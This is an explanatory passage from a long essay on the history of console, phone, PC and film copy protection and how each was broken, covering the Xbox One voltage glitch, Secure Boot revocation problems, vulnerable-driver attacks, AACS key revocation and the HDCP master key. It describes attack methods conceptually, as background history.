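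The times are also uncertain. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, which contains an earlier version of the table, gives the iPhone a month instead of 11 days. It also finds a clear correlation between the quality of a device's security and the time it took to break, which could also explain why the PlayStation 3 lasted four years. There are too few devices to separate the effect of security quality from that of official support for hobbyists. It's reasonable to believe fail0verflow's account of its motives, and to conclude that such support removes some skilled attackers, though not the ones who want to sell piracy devices.

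### An attack that costs more than ten games

Microsoft stopped aiming for perfect security with the Xbox One, released in November 2013. Tony Chen, who led development of the console's security at Microsoft, explained the approach at two conferences in 2019. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the goal was to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600. In terms of the earlier formula, Microsoft was trying to raise m, the cost of applying a break to each device, above what the break was worth to its user.

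The designers assumed that the owner could read or alter everything outside the main processor chip, including the disk, flash memory and main memory. They trusted only the chip, because modifying its tiny features would cost far more than $600. No secret crossed a bus in readable form, so Huang's method would not work. When the console loaded a game, the chip decrypted it and re-encrypted it with a different key before storing it in memory.

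A separate security processor inside the chip controlled start-up. It recorded a hash of each stage, much as a TPM does, and made each key available only at the stage that needed it. Fuses prevented a return to older firmware. The operating system was stored in a read-only file that updates replaced as a whole, so restarting the console returned it to a known state.

The designers also planned for the possibility that attackers would break the console's software. *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026) describes every layer above the boot ROM, the first code that the security processor runs, as disposable. An attacker who broke one version's kernel, or even its hypervisor, could not use that break to decrypt the next version or the games that required it. The boot ROM could not be replaced because it was built permanently into the chip.

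The Xbox One appears to have gone almost six years without anyone cracking it for piracy or cheating, as Chen (2019) said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. Chen was wrong to say the same of Sony's PlayStation 4, because by early 2018 public exploits allowed owners of consoles with older firmware to run pirated games.

### The 2026 break in the Xbox One's boot code

In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM at the RE//verse conference. It relies on glitching, which disturbs a chip's power or timing for an instant so that the chip skips or garbles an instruction. In 2011, hackers had used a glitch on the Xbox 360's reset signal to get past its start-up check. The Xbox One was not vulnerable to that method, and its boot ROM contained random delays and repeated checks to defeat similar attacks.

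Gaasedelen instead attacked the Xbox One by briefly lowering its processor's voltage. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) quotes an account in which two voltage drops had to succeed in a row, one to stop the chip from setting up its memory protection and the other to make it jump to data he controlled. He first had to build his own tools to see what the chip was doing, because almost nothing was visible from outside.

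TechSpot calls the Xbox One hack the first public and reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Pure Xbox (2026) points out that Microsoft can't repair the flaw because it is in the chip. The hack works only on the original 2013 model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for most people. According to Weston's *Hardening With Hardware* (2018), Microsoft had added protection against this kind of attack to the Xbox One X of 2017.

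The boot ROM had lasted more than twelve years. In 2024 a researcher had already released an exploit for the kernel that runs the console's apps, but it did not give control of the hypervisor, and Microsoft fixed the flaw with an update.

The Xbox One is also hard to compare with other consoles because people had less reason to attack it. Since 2016 Microsoft had let owners switch it to a developer mode that runs their own programs, so hobbyists had less need to break its security. Microsoft had also sold most of its own new games for Windows, so pirates could often copy the PC version instead. Even so, the Xbox One came much closer to its makers' goal than any earlier console, and it did so by making attacks expensive, an approach Steil had thought pointless.

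### The Switch and its borrowed chip

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017 with an Nvidia chip that other companies also used. In April 2018, separate groups published a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. A recovery mode, meant for factory and repair use, accepted data over USB and copied it into memory without checking how much the sender had asked it to copy. An owner could therefore overwrite part of the start-up program before it checked any signature. The group fail0verflow, which was usually wary of releasing exploits that pirates could use, said this bug was so obvious that several people had already found it independently.

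Nintendo had by then sold nearly 18 million consoles, and no update could repair them. It could only correct the chips in new ones, which it started doing within months. The original flaw took each user little effort to exploit, since it needed no permanent change to the console. Later modifications for the corrected models used glitching and took much more effort, because owners had to open the console and solder in extra parts. Console modification still thrived, and Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, used it as his main example of how physical access defeats such protections.

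Nintendo turned to the courts and to its servers. In 2022, a US court sentenced Gary Bowser, who had helped to sell Switch modification devices, to 40 months in prison. Each Switch has its own digital certificate that identifies it to Nintendo's online services. If Nintendo bans that certificate, the console loses access to those services, even with a new user account.

### iPhones, from web pages to million-dollar exploits

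Early iPhones were easy to jailbreak. In 2007, 2010 and 2011, an owner could do it by visiting a web page that exploited flaws in how the phone handled images or documents. A criminal's page could have used the same flaws to take over the phone, so Apple had a good reason to fix them besides controlling owners, and most owners wanted the fixes. In July 2010, the Librarian of Congress exempted phone jailbreaking from US law's ban on circumvention.

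In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). Apple couldn't repair those phones, but its newer chips did not have the flaw.

The damage was limited because the attack needs a cable and does not survive a restart, which makes it much more useful to a phone's owner than to a remote attacker. It also doesn't defeat the Secure Enclave, a separate processor in the phone that protects the keys to the user's data. In 2020 Apple changed the Enclave's software on some affected models so that it would not decrypt that data if the phone had started in the mode the attack requires. Owners could still jailbreak those models, but they had to turn off the passcode.

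Phones with newer chips have been much harder to jailbreak. In May 2020, a public jailbreak worked on the newest version of iOS, and Apple fixed the flaw it used about nine days later. The main public jailbreaks that followed, up to 2024, worked on versions that Apple had already replaced, often a year or more earlier.

One cause is that Apple now builds defences against whole types of flaw into its chips. A common type is the use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using the old address. An attacker who can fill that memory with their own data in the meantime may be able to take control. The iPhones of 2025 attach a small tag to each piece of memory and to each address that refers to it. When the program frees the memory, the memory's tag changes and no longer matches the tag on the old address, so the processor blocks any later access through that address.

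The other cause is money. Zerodium, a company that bought exploits to resell to governments, offered $1 million for an iPhone attack in 2015 and $2 million in 2019. Crowdfense, a competitor, advertised $5 million to $7 million in 2024. In October 2025, Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, and bonuses could bring a payment above $5 million. These are advertised maximums for attacks that take over a phone remotely, usually without any action by its user. A jailbreak can be much simpler because the owner cooperates, but it often needs the same kind of kernel flaw, and anyone who finds one now has a strong financial reason to sell it rather than release it for free.

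Refusing a bounty can lead a hacker to plan a public release, as in a recent PlayStation 5 case. Parreno (2026) reports in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* that a hacker called Jordy submitted two use-after-free flaws to a bounty programme. The programme refused to pay because someone else had already reported them, and Jordy then announced a public release.

### What the maker can do after a break

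| Device | Release | First serious break | Cause | Could the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Shared key crossed a readable bus, and the check on the bootloader did nothing | Not in consoles already sold |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 2006 | Disc drive's firmware could be changed | Partly |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Software flaws, then a reused signature nonce | Partly, with new keys |
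| iPhone | 2007 | 2007 | Software flaws | Yes, by update |
| iPhone 4S to X | 2011–2017 | 2019 (boot ROM) | Flaw in the boot ROM | No, only in new chips |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | 2017–2018 | Kernel flaws in older firmware | Yes, by update |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026 (boot ROM) | Voltage glitches during start-up | No, but later models had protection |
| Switch | 2017 | 2018 | Unchecked length in the boot ROM | No, only in new chips |
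| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 2022 | Kernel flaws in older firmware | Yes, by update |

An update fixes a flaw only on devices whose owners install it, and owners who want a jailbreak will avoid it. Makers therefore require the new version for things owners want, such as new games, so that keeping the jailbreak means giving those up. A PlayStation 5 jailbreak released in September 2026 worked on firmware as recent as 13.60, which covered every console not updated in about the past week. But according to Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation*, players were already reporting that the download version of one new game needed firmware 14.00 for its latest update.

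Owners who jailbreak a PlayStation 5 also lose access to Sony's servers, as Windows Central's *You can now play Gears of War* notes, and Harper (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here*, warns of permanent bans on the account and the console. Losing online access has no effect on owners who are content to stay offline with the games they have.

AI tools may now be reducing F, the effort needed to find a break. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that someone has jailbroken the Switch 2, released in June 2025, with help from OpenAI's programming tool Codex, though with limitations. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes a wave of AI-assisted modification by people with little expertise, and says that Microsoft is trying to work with it through a new division called Xbox Labs. It's too early to know how far this will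 go. Making breaks easier to find would hurt designs like the Switch's most, because applying a break to them takes almost no effort. It would do less against the original Xbox One, where each owner would still need to attack a physical chip.

PC makers can't easily copy the approach that worked best. A console maker knows exactly which chips are in every machine and can reject any others. It can also update the whole system at once and ban a machine by its factory-set identity. PCs combine parts and drivers from hundreds of companies, and their owners expect to replace components, choose an operating system and switch off Secure Boot if it gets in the way. A PC control has to allow for all of this, and each signed component it accepts may contain a flaw that lets the owner bypass the control.

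## Signed drivers, trusted computing and Secure Boot on PCs, 1999 to 2026

In October 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to bring some of the controls of a closed device to the PC. The alliance published its first specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in 2001, and the Trusted Computing Group took over the work in 2003.

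Microsoft planned to build much more on that chip through a project code-named Palladium, which became public in June 2002. Windows would still run whatever the owner installed. A small second kernel called the nexus would operate alongside it, running selected programs in memory that Windows could not read. Those programs could use sealed keys and remote attestation, and exchange data with the keyboard and screen without Windows recording it. A bank could accept a payment from an infected PC, a company could circulate a document that only its own staff could open, and a film service could release its keys only to an unmodified player.

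### The dispute over trusted computing

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, set out the best-known objections in his *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). He expected control of the PC to pass from its owner to whoever wrote the rules for its software, who could then delete files remotely or make documents unreadable after a set date. His main argument was that trusted computing would raise the cost of switching to other software, and that software companies would raise their prices to match. A law firm that wants to leave Microsoft Office can install a competing program and convert its files. Under trusted computing, if a thousand clients had sent the firm sealed documents, it would first need permission from each of them.

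Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002). He was concerned about the right to modify programs. A server that accepts only programs with known hashes will reject an edited program, even if the licence allows the edit and the edit is harmless.

David Safford of IBM replied in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) that the chip was a poor tool for DRM because its designers had built it to protect users' keys from malicious software, not from an owner with laboratory equipment, and because owners could switch it off. Researchers have since confirmed the weakness to physical attacks by recording disk-encryption keys as they passed from a separate TPM to the processor, much as Huang recorded the Xbox's hidden code. Microsoft said that Palladium would be optional and open to any software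 publisher. Peter Biddle, who led the project and co-wrote the darknet paper, told a 2002 conference that his team knew of no way to use it against software piracy. The cryptographer Lucky Green responded by applying for patents on ways to do so.

Microsoft set most of Palladium aside in 2004. The part that reached customers was BitLocker, which shipped with Windows Vista and protects the owner's own disk. The sealed documents that Anderson feared never became the normal way to exchange files. However, some online games now reject players whose PCs do not supply an attestation report, although Anderson's critics had argued that participation would stay voluntary. Parts of the design also returned under other names. Windows 10 (2015) can use a hypervisor to isolate a small protected environment from the main kernel, and Windows 11 (2021) officially requires a TPM.

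### Signed drivers and a kernel that checks itself

Meanwhile, Microsoft had a more urgent problem in the Windows kernel. According to Magdy and Zohdy's *An In-Depth Look at Windows Kernel Threats*, the years before 2006 were chaotic. Anyone who could compile a driver could load it, rootkits were common, and security products running in the same kernel often crashed the machine while trying to remove them.

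The 64-bit edition of Vista refused to load drivers without a valid signature. It included PatchGuard, which checks at irregular intervals whether anything has altered important kernel tables, and halts the computer if so. Sony BMG's XCP hid files by altering one of those tables, so PatchGuard would have halted any PC running it. Security companies complained that their products relied on similar changes, and Microsoft gave them approved interfaces instead. PatchGuard has the same privileges as the drivers it guards against, so a skilled attacker can disable it, but this takes work, and the method may stop working after the next update.

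These measures worked well against ordinary malware. Magdy and Zohdy report that the measures made a class of rootkit techniques unusable, and that one widespread rootkit, ZeroAccess, moved out of the kernel entirely and ran as an ordinary program. In *EDR killers explained*, the security company ESET describes rootkits as largely rare in modern cybercrime.

Attackers with more skill or money found other ways into the kernel. Magdy and Zohdy collected more than 60 notable threats with a kernel component, found in real attacks between April 2015 and October 2022. They classed 48 percent as bypassing the signature check, often through flawed signed drivers. Another 29 percent had signatures from stolen, bought or fraudulently obtained certificates, and 23 percent attacked the start-up process or the firmware. Spies accounted for 43 percent of the threats and ransomware gangs for 16 percent.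 Public reports rose from four in 2015 to twenty in 2022, although the count also depends on what security companies choose to investigate and publish.

### Why a signed driver can still be dangerous

A driver's signature covers its code but not the requests that other programs send it later. For example, a utility that adjusts a PC's fans installs a driver to control the hardware on request, because ordinary programs can't reach it directly. If the developer is careless, the driver may write any value to any memory address at the request of any program. Windows loads the driver because its signature is genuine, and a hostile program can then use it to overwrite part of the kernel.

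Fixing the driver doesn't stop attackers, because they can bring their own copy of the old version, whose signature is still valid. Xbox hackers did the same when they reinstalled an old version of the console's menu program. On PCs this is a vulnerable-driver attack, which security researchers usually call "bring your own vulnerable driver".

Loading a driver requires administrator rights, which already give an attacker control of most of a PC. Monzani, Parata and colleagues explain in *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* that malware still loads drivers because Windows protects some programs, including security software, even from administrators, and only code running in the kernel can shut them down. A home PC's owner is usually its administrator, so owners can use the same attack to remove a restriction. The flawed driver may even come from the company that imposed the restriction. Ransomware criminals,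 for example, used a game's anti-cheat driver to shut down antivirus software.

Microsoft has added tests to the signing process, but they have limits. In 2021 it signed a malicious driver submitted through its certification programme, and in December 2022 it suspended several developer accounts for similar abuse. Testing also can't cover data that a driver receives after certification. In July 2024, a faulty data file from the security company CrowdStrike made its driver crash about 8.5 million Windows machines.

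Windows can also use the hypervisor to protect its code checks. Microsoft turns on this feature, called memory integrity, by default on most new Windows 11 PCs. With it, an attacker who controls the main kernel can no longer disable the signature check by changing a value in memory. However, a flawed driver with a valid signature can still load, and the hypervisor cannot detect illegitimate requests to that driver.

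### Microsoft's list of banned drivers

The remaining defence is to ban flawed drivers individually. Microsoft (2022) says it introduced its driver blocklist as an optional feature in Windows 10 version 1809, released in 2018. The list was turned on by default on all devices with Windows 11 version 22H2.

Microsoft (December 2021) described the policy as blocking driver vulnerabilities that its security teams had confirmed. In 2022, the researcher Will Dormann found that many PCs had received no new entries for almost three years (The Stack, *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS*). Microsoft at first dismissed the finding, then admitted to a "gap in synchronization across OS versions" (TechRadar, *Microsoft's own mistake may have left users at risk of malware attacks*). An October 2022 update gave older versions of Windows the same list as the newest version.

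The list is also deliberately incomplete. Microsoft says it often delays blocking a driver while the maker moves customers to a repaired version, because a block can disable hardware or crash the machine. Microsoft typically updates the list only once or twice a year, with each major Windows release, but now also offers the latest list as an optional update.

Blocking a flawed driver can break programs that depend on it, but delaying the block gives attackers more time to use it. In April 2026, Microsoft blocked a driver used by some backup programs. Its flaw had been public since 2023, so attackers had more than two years to use it. Microsoft warned in *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) that customers with the old driver might no longer be able to open their backup images.

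Nobody knows what share of dangerous drivers the list covers. Monzani and colleagues found 420 hashes on it, compared with 1,805 drivers in a public catalogue of vulnerable ones. Most of the catalogued drivers still loaded on fully updated Windows. TechRadar's *Microsoft takes action to eliminate potential Windows 11 vulnerability* notes that the list can also ban drivers by name, version or certificate. One such rule may cover many files, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Monzani and colleagues also built a monitored virtual PC and ran 8,779 programs associated with 773 signed drivers. Among drivers that nobody had reported as vulnerable, 48 showed suspicious behaviour, and the researchers confirmed that seven of these were vulnerable.

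ESET tracks almost 90 tools that criminals use to disable security software. Of these, 54 depend on a total of just 35 vulnerable drivers. Blocking all 35 would disrupt many gangs at once, but perhaps not for long. ESET estimates that thousands of legitimate drivers are vulnerable, and it has seen developers switch a tool to a different driver with few other changes.

### The 2026 change to driver trust

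From the early 2000s, Windows also trusted drivers that Microsoft hadn't tested, if their developers had signed them with certificates from approved outside companies. The developers had to protect the signing keys themselves. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, acknowledges that this led to theft and abuse. Microsoft ended the programme in 2021, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers.

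In early 2026, criminals used an old EnCase driver whose certificate had been revoked more than ten years before, according to Help Net Security's *Why a decade-old EnCase driver still works as an EDR killer*. Their malware could shut down 59 security products. The Windows kernel does not check the usual lists of revoked certificates, because drivers load before the network is available and the check would slow start-up. Microsoft had also exempted drivers with certificates issued before July 29, 2015 from its later signing rules, and the EnCase driver's certificate dated from 2006.

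Since April 2026, recent versions of Windows have had a policy of accepting only drivers that are certified by Microsoft or on an allow list of widely used older ones. Each PC starts in an evaluation period, during which Windows loads and records the drivers it would otherwise block. Waxman announced a period of 100 hours of use and three restarts, but Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* now gives 250 hours. If the PC loads a driver that the policy would block, the counts of hours and restarts return to zero, so a PC that regularly uses such a driver may never start blocking. An attacker's old driver would also load during the evaluation period and postpone enforcement.

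The policy is an improvement on PCs that reach enforcement, because it blocks old drivers unless Microsoft has approved them. It does not protect against flaws in drivers that Microsoft has certified. It also does not bind the owner. Since July 2026, an administrator has been able to turn it off and restart without changing Secure Boot. Organisations that control their PCs' Secure Boot keys can instead add their own driver signers, which is close to the override that Schoen wanted employers to have.

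### Who holds the Secure Boot keys

All these checks run after the kernel has started. Malware called a bootkit loads earlier and can alter the kernel before it checks anything. One rootkit family moved from the kernel to the start-up process in this way after driver signing arrived. Secure Boot, which reached most new PCs with Windows 8 in 2012, was the industry's answer. Four stores in the firmware control it:

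| Store | Who normally controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Key (PK) | PC maker | Authorises changes to the key exchange keys |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Microsoft, often also the PC maker | Authorise changes to the two lists below |
| Allowed list (DB) | Microsoft and the PC maker | Names the signers and files that may start |
| Revoked list (DBX) | Mainly Microsoft | Names those that may not |

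Any holder of a key exchange key can change Secure Boot's lists of allowed and disallowed signatures, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. Microsoft signs start-up code for other companies. Most Linux distributions use shim, a small program that Microsoft signs and that checks the distribution's own bootloader.

This arrangement gave Microsoft much power over which operating systems would start, and the Free Software Foundation campaigned against it in 2011. Microsoft's rules for Windows 8 required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn Secure Boot off and enrol their own keys, but forbade both on Windows tablets with Arm processors. In 2015 Microsoft let makers of Windows 10 PCs leave out the option to turn Secure Boot off, though most still provide it.

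Secure Boot has made bootkits harder to write. Magdy and Zohdy credit it with helping to eliminate older bootkits and pushing attackers towards the firmware, where attacks cost more to develop. But according to Microsoft, all Windows devices have carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, so a flaw in one file signed under them can affect nearly every PC until someone revokes the file.

### Failures from 2016 to 2025

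In August 2016, two researchers known as MY123 and Slipstream published a flaw in how Windows read its Secure Boot policies, small signed files that set the rules for start-up. Microsoft had signed a supplementary policy for its own testing. Older versions of the Windows boot manager did not recognise supplementary policies, so they treated it as a complete policy and stopped checking what they loaded. No key had leaked, although the press reported a leaked "golden key". Microsoft blocked the policy in July, about four months after the researchers first reported the flaw, and then began revoking old boot managers. It could not revoke them all without disabling installation discs and backups that contained them.

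In July 2020 the security company Eclypsium announced BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the bootloader on most Linux systems. GRUB copied text from its settings file into memory without properly limiting the length. The signature covered the program but not the settings file, so an attacker could take over an approved bootloader by editing that file. Windows PCs were exposed too, because most would start a copy of GRUB signed under Microsoft's certificate. Owners could install the revocations of vulnerable bootloaders by hand on the day of the announcement, but Microsoft delayed automatic installation for testing.

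BlackLotus, sold to criminals for $5,000, was the first bootkit known to bypass Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 in real attacks. ESET published its analysis in March 2023. The malware carried an old Windows boot manager with a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022, but Microsoft had not revoked the vulnerable versions. In May 2023 Microsoft released a revocation covering boot managers with that flaw or a related one, but left it off by default. It later said it would not make revocation compulsory before January 2026.

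PKfail originated higher up the chain of trust, in the Platform Key. The firmware company AMI had supplied PC makers with sample keys, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which the PC makers were supposed to replace before selling their machines. The security company Binarly reported in July 2024 that nearly 900 models had shipped with such keys over twelve years. The private half of one key had leaked in 2022. Anyone who held it could approve any start-up code on the models that used that key. Microsoft's revocation list could not prevent this, because the holder could also rewrite the list.

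In the 2025 cases, companies had obtained signatures for tools that were far too permissive. Recovery software from seven vendors shared a component that would load unsigned code. ESET reported the component in July 2024, and Microsoft revoked it in January 2025. Binarly reported that a firmware-updating tool for rugged tablets could be made to disable Secure Boot, and Microsoft revoked 14 related files in June 2025, less than four months after the report. That October, Eclypsium described signed diagnostic programs that could edit memory directly, which were on about 200,000 Framework computers.

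| Case | Machines or models exposed | Time to revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy leak, 2016 | Potentially every Windows device with Secure Boot | About 4 months, incomplete |
| BootHole, 2020 | Most PCs with Secure Boot | Same day by hand, later for automatic updates |
| BlackLotus, 2023 | Most Windows PCs, number infected unknown | 16 months after the fix, and then optional |
| PKfail, 2024 | Nearly 900 models | No central revocation, only firmware updates for each model |
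| Recovery software, 2025 | Most PCs with Secure Boot | 6 months |
| Firmware-updating tool, 2025 | Most PCs with Secure Boot | Under 4 months |
| Framework diagnostics, 2025 | About 200,000 computers | Separate updates for each model |

### Why revocation can stop a PC from starting

A PC's bootloader may be one of the files Microsoft wants to ban. If the ban arrives before the replacement bootloader, the PC will not start, even from its old recovery disc. Reinstalling Windows won't undo the ban, because the list of banned files is stored in the firmware. Revoking a whole certificate is even riskier. The certificate that covers Linux bootloaders also covers start-up code on many graphics cards, so a PC that stopped trusting it might not display a picture.

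New Secure Boot bans can also interfere with disk encryption. The firmware includes the Secure Boot lists in its start-up measurements, so adding a ban changes the value of a register in the TPM. Unless Windows prepares for the change, the TPM does not release BitLocker's sealed key, and an owner who can't find the recovery password loses access to the disk.

Firmware also has little space for its list of banned boot software. According to the shim developers, BootHole alone added 150 file hashes and three certificates to the list, which took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available. Three incidents of that size would use nearly all of the space.

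Linux developers responded with generation numbers. If every vulnerable build of GRUB carries the number 1 and every repaired build carries 2, the PC needs to store only one rule, that GRUB must be at least generation 2. Shim then refuses every older build without needing its hash. In August 2024 Microsoft distributed a rule of this kind. Microsoft meant to exclude PCs that also ran Linux, but it failed to detect some of them, and Linux would no longer start on those machines. Microsoft issued a full fix nine months later.

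### The 2011 certificates expire

Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates were meant to last about fifteen years. Notebookcheck lists three expiry dates in 2026: June 24 for Microsoft's key exchange certificate, June 27 for the one that covers other companies' start-up code, and October 19 for the one that signs the Windows bootloader. Eclypsium's *Microsoft Secure Boot certificates expire 2026* gives June 27, not June 24, for the key exchange certificate.

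In *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), Microsoft presented the replacement of expiring Secure Boot certificates as routine maintenance. It began sending out certificates dated 2023 through Windows Update in January. Microsoft told owners in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) that most PCs would get the new certificates automatically. PCs that missed them would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates. Firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks start-up code, partly because a PC's clock is easy to change and resets when its battery dies. Expiry therefore does not disable old bootloaders with known flaws.

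Updates to the revocation list must be signed with a key exchange key that the PC trusts, and Eclypsium warns that a PC with only the expired key cannot receive new revocations. The next flawed bootloader will therefore keep working on that PC. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* notes that Windows 10 PCs without paid or extended support do not get the replacement certificates. Over time, some software, drivers and newer versions of Windows may also fail to load on PCs with outdated certificates, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026*.

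## Film and game copy protection since 2006

In 2006, the film studios had to launch two rival high-definition disc formats, HD DVD and Blu-ray, without the protection that Microsoft had promised them with Palladium. Both formats used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). On DVDs, one leaked player key had exposed every film on sale. The designers of AACS expected keys to leak again and tried to ensure that each leak would expose only the discs already sold.

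### Revoking one player out of millions

A manufacturer's DVD players shared keys, but AACS can give every player its own set of device keys. The licensing body, AACS LA, can then revoke one player without affecting others of the same model, as Felten and Halderman explained in *AACS*, a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

A disc has no room for millions of separately encrypted copies of its key. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) therefore specifies a tree of keys. The method is called broadcast encryption, and satellite television has used it too, according to Financial Cryptography's *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007). The tree splits the players into halves, quarters and so on. Every group of the form "all players in this branch except those in that smaller branch" has its own processing key. A player can calculate the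 processing key of any group it belongs to, but of no other group. With eight players, it works like this:

| Revoked players | Groups that can still play new discs | Encrypted copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | All eight | 1 |
| 3 | All except 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | All except 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 to 4 except 3, and 5 to 8 except 6 | 2 |

After r revocations, a disc needs at most 2r − 1 copies, however many players exist. In a tree of 2^h players, each player stores h(h + 1)/2 device keys. For h = 22, or about 4.2 million players, that is 253 keys. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues found the same number in a commercial software player.

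The player must also send the disc drive a certificate signed by AACS LA. The drive then sends back an identifier that only factory-pressed discs carry, and the player needs this identifier to calculate the film's final key.

AACS LA can revoke a player only if it knows which one leaked its keys. An attacker might keep the device keys secret and run a website that works out film keys for other people's discs. AACS LA can then send the site a fake disc header that only half of all players could decrypt. The site's response eliminates half the suspects, and with 4.2 million players, 22 such tests would identify the source. This method, called traitor tracing, becomes harder if the site holds keys from several players or refuses unfamiliar headers. Princeton CITP warned that an attacker could defeat it by limiting who may submit requests.

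### The leaks of 2007

Around the end of 2006, hackers began extracting keys from the memory of software players on PCs. Each key opened a single film. In February 2007, someone using the name Arnezami published a processing key that could apparently decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market, as Princeton CITP reported. One key could work on every disc because AACS LA had not yet revoked anything, so all discs used the same groups in the tree and the same processing keys.

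AACS LA sent legal demands to websites that had posted the key, and internet users responded by posting it in thousands of other places. In April, AACS LA announced new versions of the affected software players. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out that revoking the old keys would also stop law-abiding customers from playing new discs unless they updated.

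The first discs that excluded the old keys were due in shops on May 22, 2007, but SlySoft, which sold disc-copying software, could decrypt them several days earlier. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) noted that disc producers would have to wait another 90 days before making the next change. Even with faster procedures, pressing and shipping discs would take several weeks. Attackers could also extract keys from several players at once and release each new one only after AACS LA had revoked the last.

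Richard Doherty, a Microsoft executive closely involved with AACS LA, replied that the original attack had been on certain software players. He still had complete faith in the system, according to DVDBack23's *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (2007). His faith was partly justified, since revocation protected new discs from old keys, but keys had to be revoked repeatedly. Over the next two years, new versions of the key list lasted from no time at all to about six months. According to *Full AACSess*, a 2023 CCC conference talk, hackers regularly took new keys from software updates and from the PlayStation 3's firmware.

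Revoking a device key can also backfire, because the key still opens every older disc and an attacker who had kept it private no longer has a reason to keep it secret. Princeton CITP therefore argued that AACS LA might sometimes do better not to revoke a key it knows is compromised.

### How fast is fast enough?

Felten reduced the contest to two numbers in a model for Princeton CITP. C is the average time attackers need to compromise another player, and L measures how long a disc keeps earning most of its money. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep roughly this share of the revenue that unbreakable protection would have earned them:

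share kept = C/(C + L)

| Time to compromise a player (C) | Commercial life of a disc (L) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 12 weeks | 20% |
| 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 50% |
| 108 weeks | 12 weeks | 90% |

Felten had no good data for C or L, but he guessed that C would be weeks and L months, in which case the studios would lose most of the benefit. One reader objected that none of the ten best-selling DVDs had been on the chart for more than five weeks, so L might be much shorter. The model also assumes that protection increases revenue. Felten couldn't play his own discs on his computer because AACS did not accept its video card, and if enough buyers had the same trouble, the studios would earn more without protection.

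### The HDCP master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the signal on the cable between a player and a screen. The GNU Project's *UHD Blu-ray Denies Your Freedom*, a campaign page against DRM, describes the aim as preventing the screen from recording the film except in a very degraded form.

The two devices have to agree on a key although they have never been connected before and may have no internet access. The first version of HDCP used a secret square table of numbers for this. Each device had a public list of numbers, and the licensing body multiplied that list by the table to produce the device's private list. In a toy version, the table's rows are (3, 5) and (5, 2).

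| Device | Public list | Private list | Calculation of the shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | (1, 2) | (13, 9) | 3×13 + 1×9 = 48 |
| Screen | (3, 1) | (14, 17) | 1×14 + 2×17 = 48 |

Each device combines its own private list with the other's public list, and both get 48. But the private lists also reveal the table. If the numbers in its first row are x and y, the player's lists give x + 2y = 13 and the screen's give 3x + y = 14, so x = 3 and y = 5. The same method gives the second row.

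The real table had 40 rows, so the keys of about 40 suitable devices were enough to reconstruct it. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues published this attack in 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. In September 2010 somebody anonymously posted the whole table, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. The public has never learned how that person got it.

HDCP's revocation list was now useless because anyone with the table could generate keys for a device not on the list. Piracy changed little, since copying a compressed film from its disc was already easier than capturing the signal on a cable. Intel had already designed a second version of HDCP that does not depend on such a table.

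### 4K discs and Intel's protected memory

AACS LA changed its approach for Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K format that reached shops in 2016. It kept the AACS2 specification secret and made licensees sign confidentiality agreements. Software players on PCs had been the weak point in 2007, because their keys were in memory that the owner could read. AACS2 therefore required a trusted execution environment, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which keeps selected code and data in protected memory called an enclave.

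CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software player licensed for these discs. As van Schaik and colleagues describe, it came without any AACS2 keys. To get them, its enclave sent an attestation report to CyberLink's server, which asked Intel to check the signature. If Intel confirmed that the report came from a genuine enclave, the server sent the keys.

In August 2018, academic researchers published Foreshadow, an attack on SGX. To save time, a processor starts calculating with data before it finishes checking whether the program may read that data. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the calculation leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Foreshadow used those traces to read enclave memory, including the keys needed to forge attestation reports.

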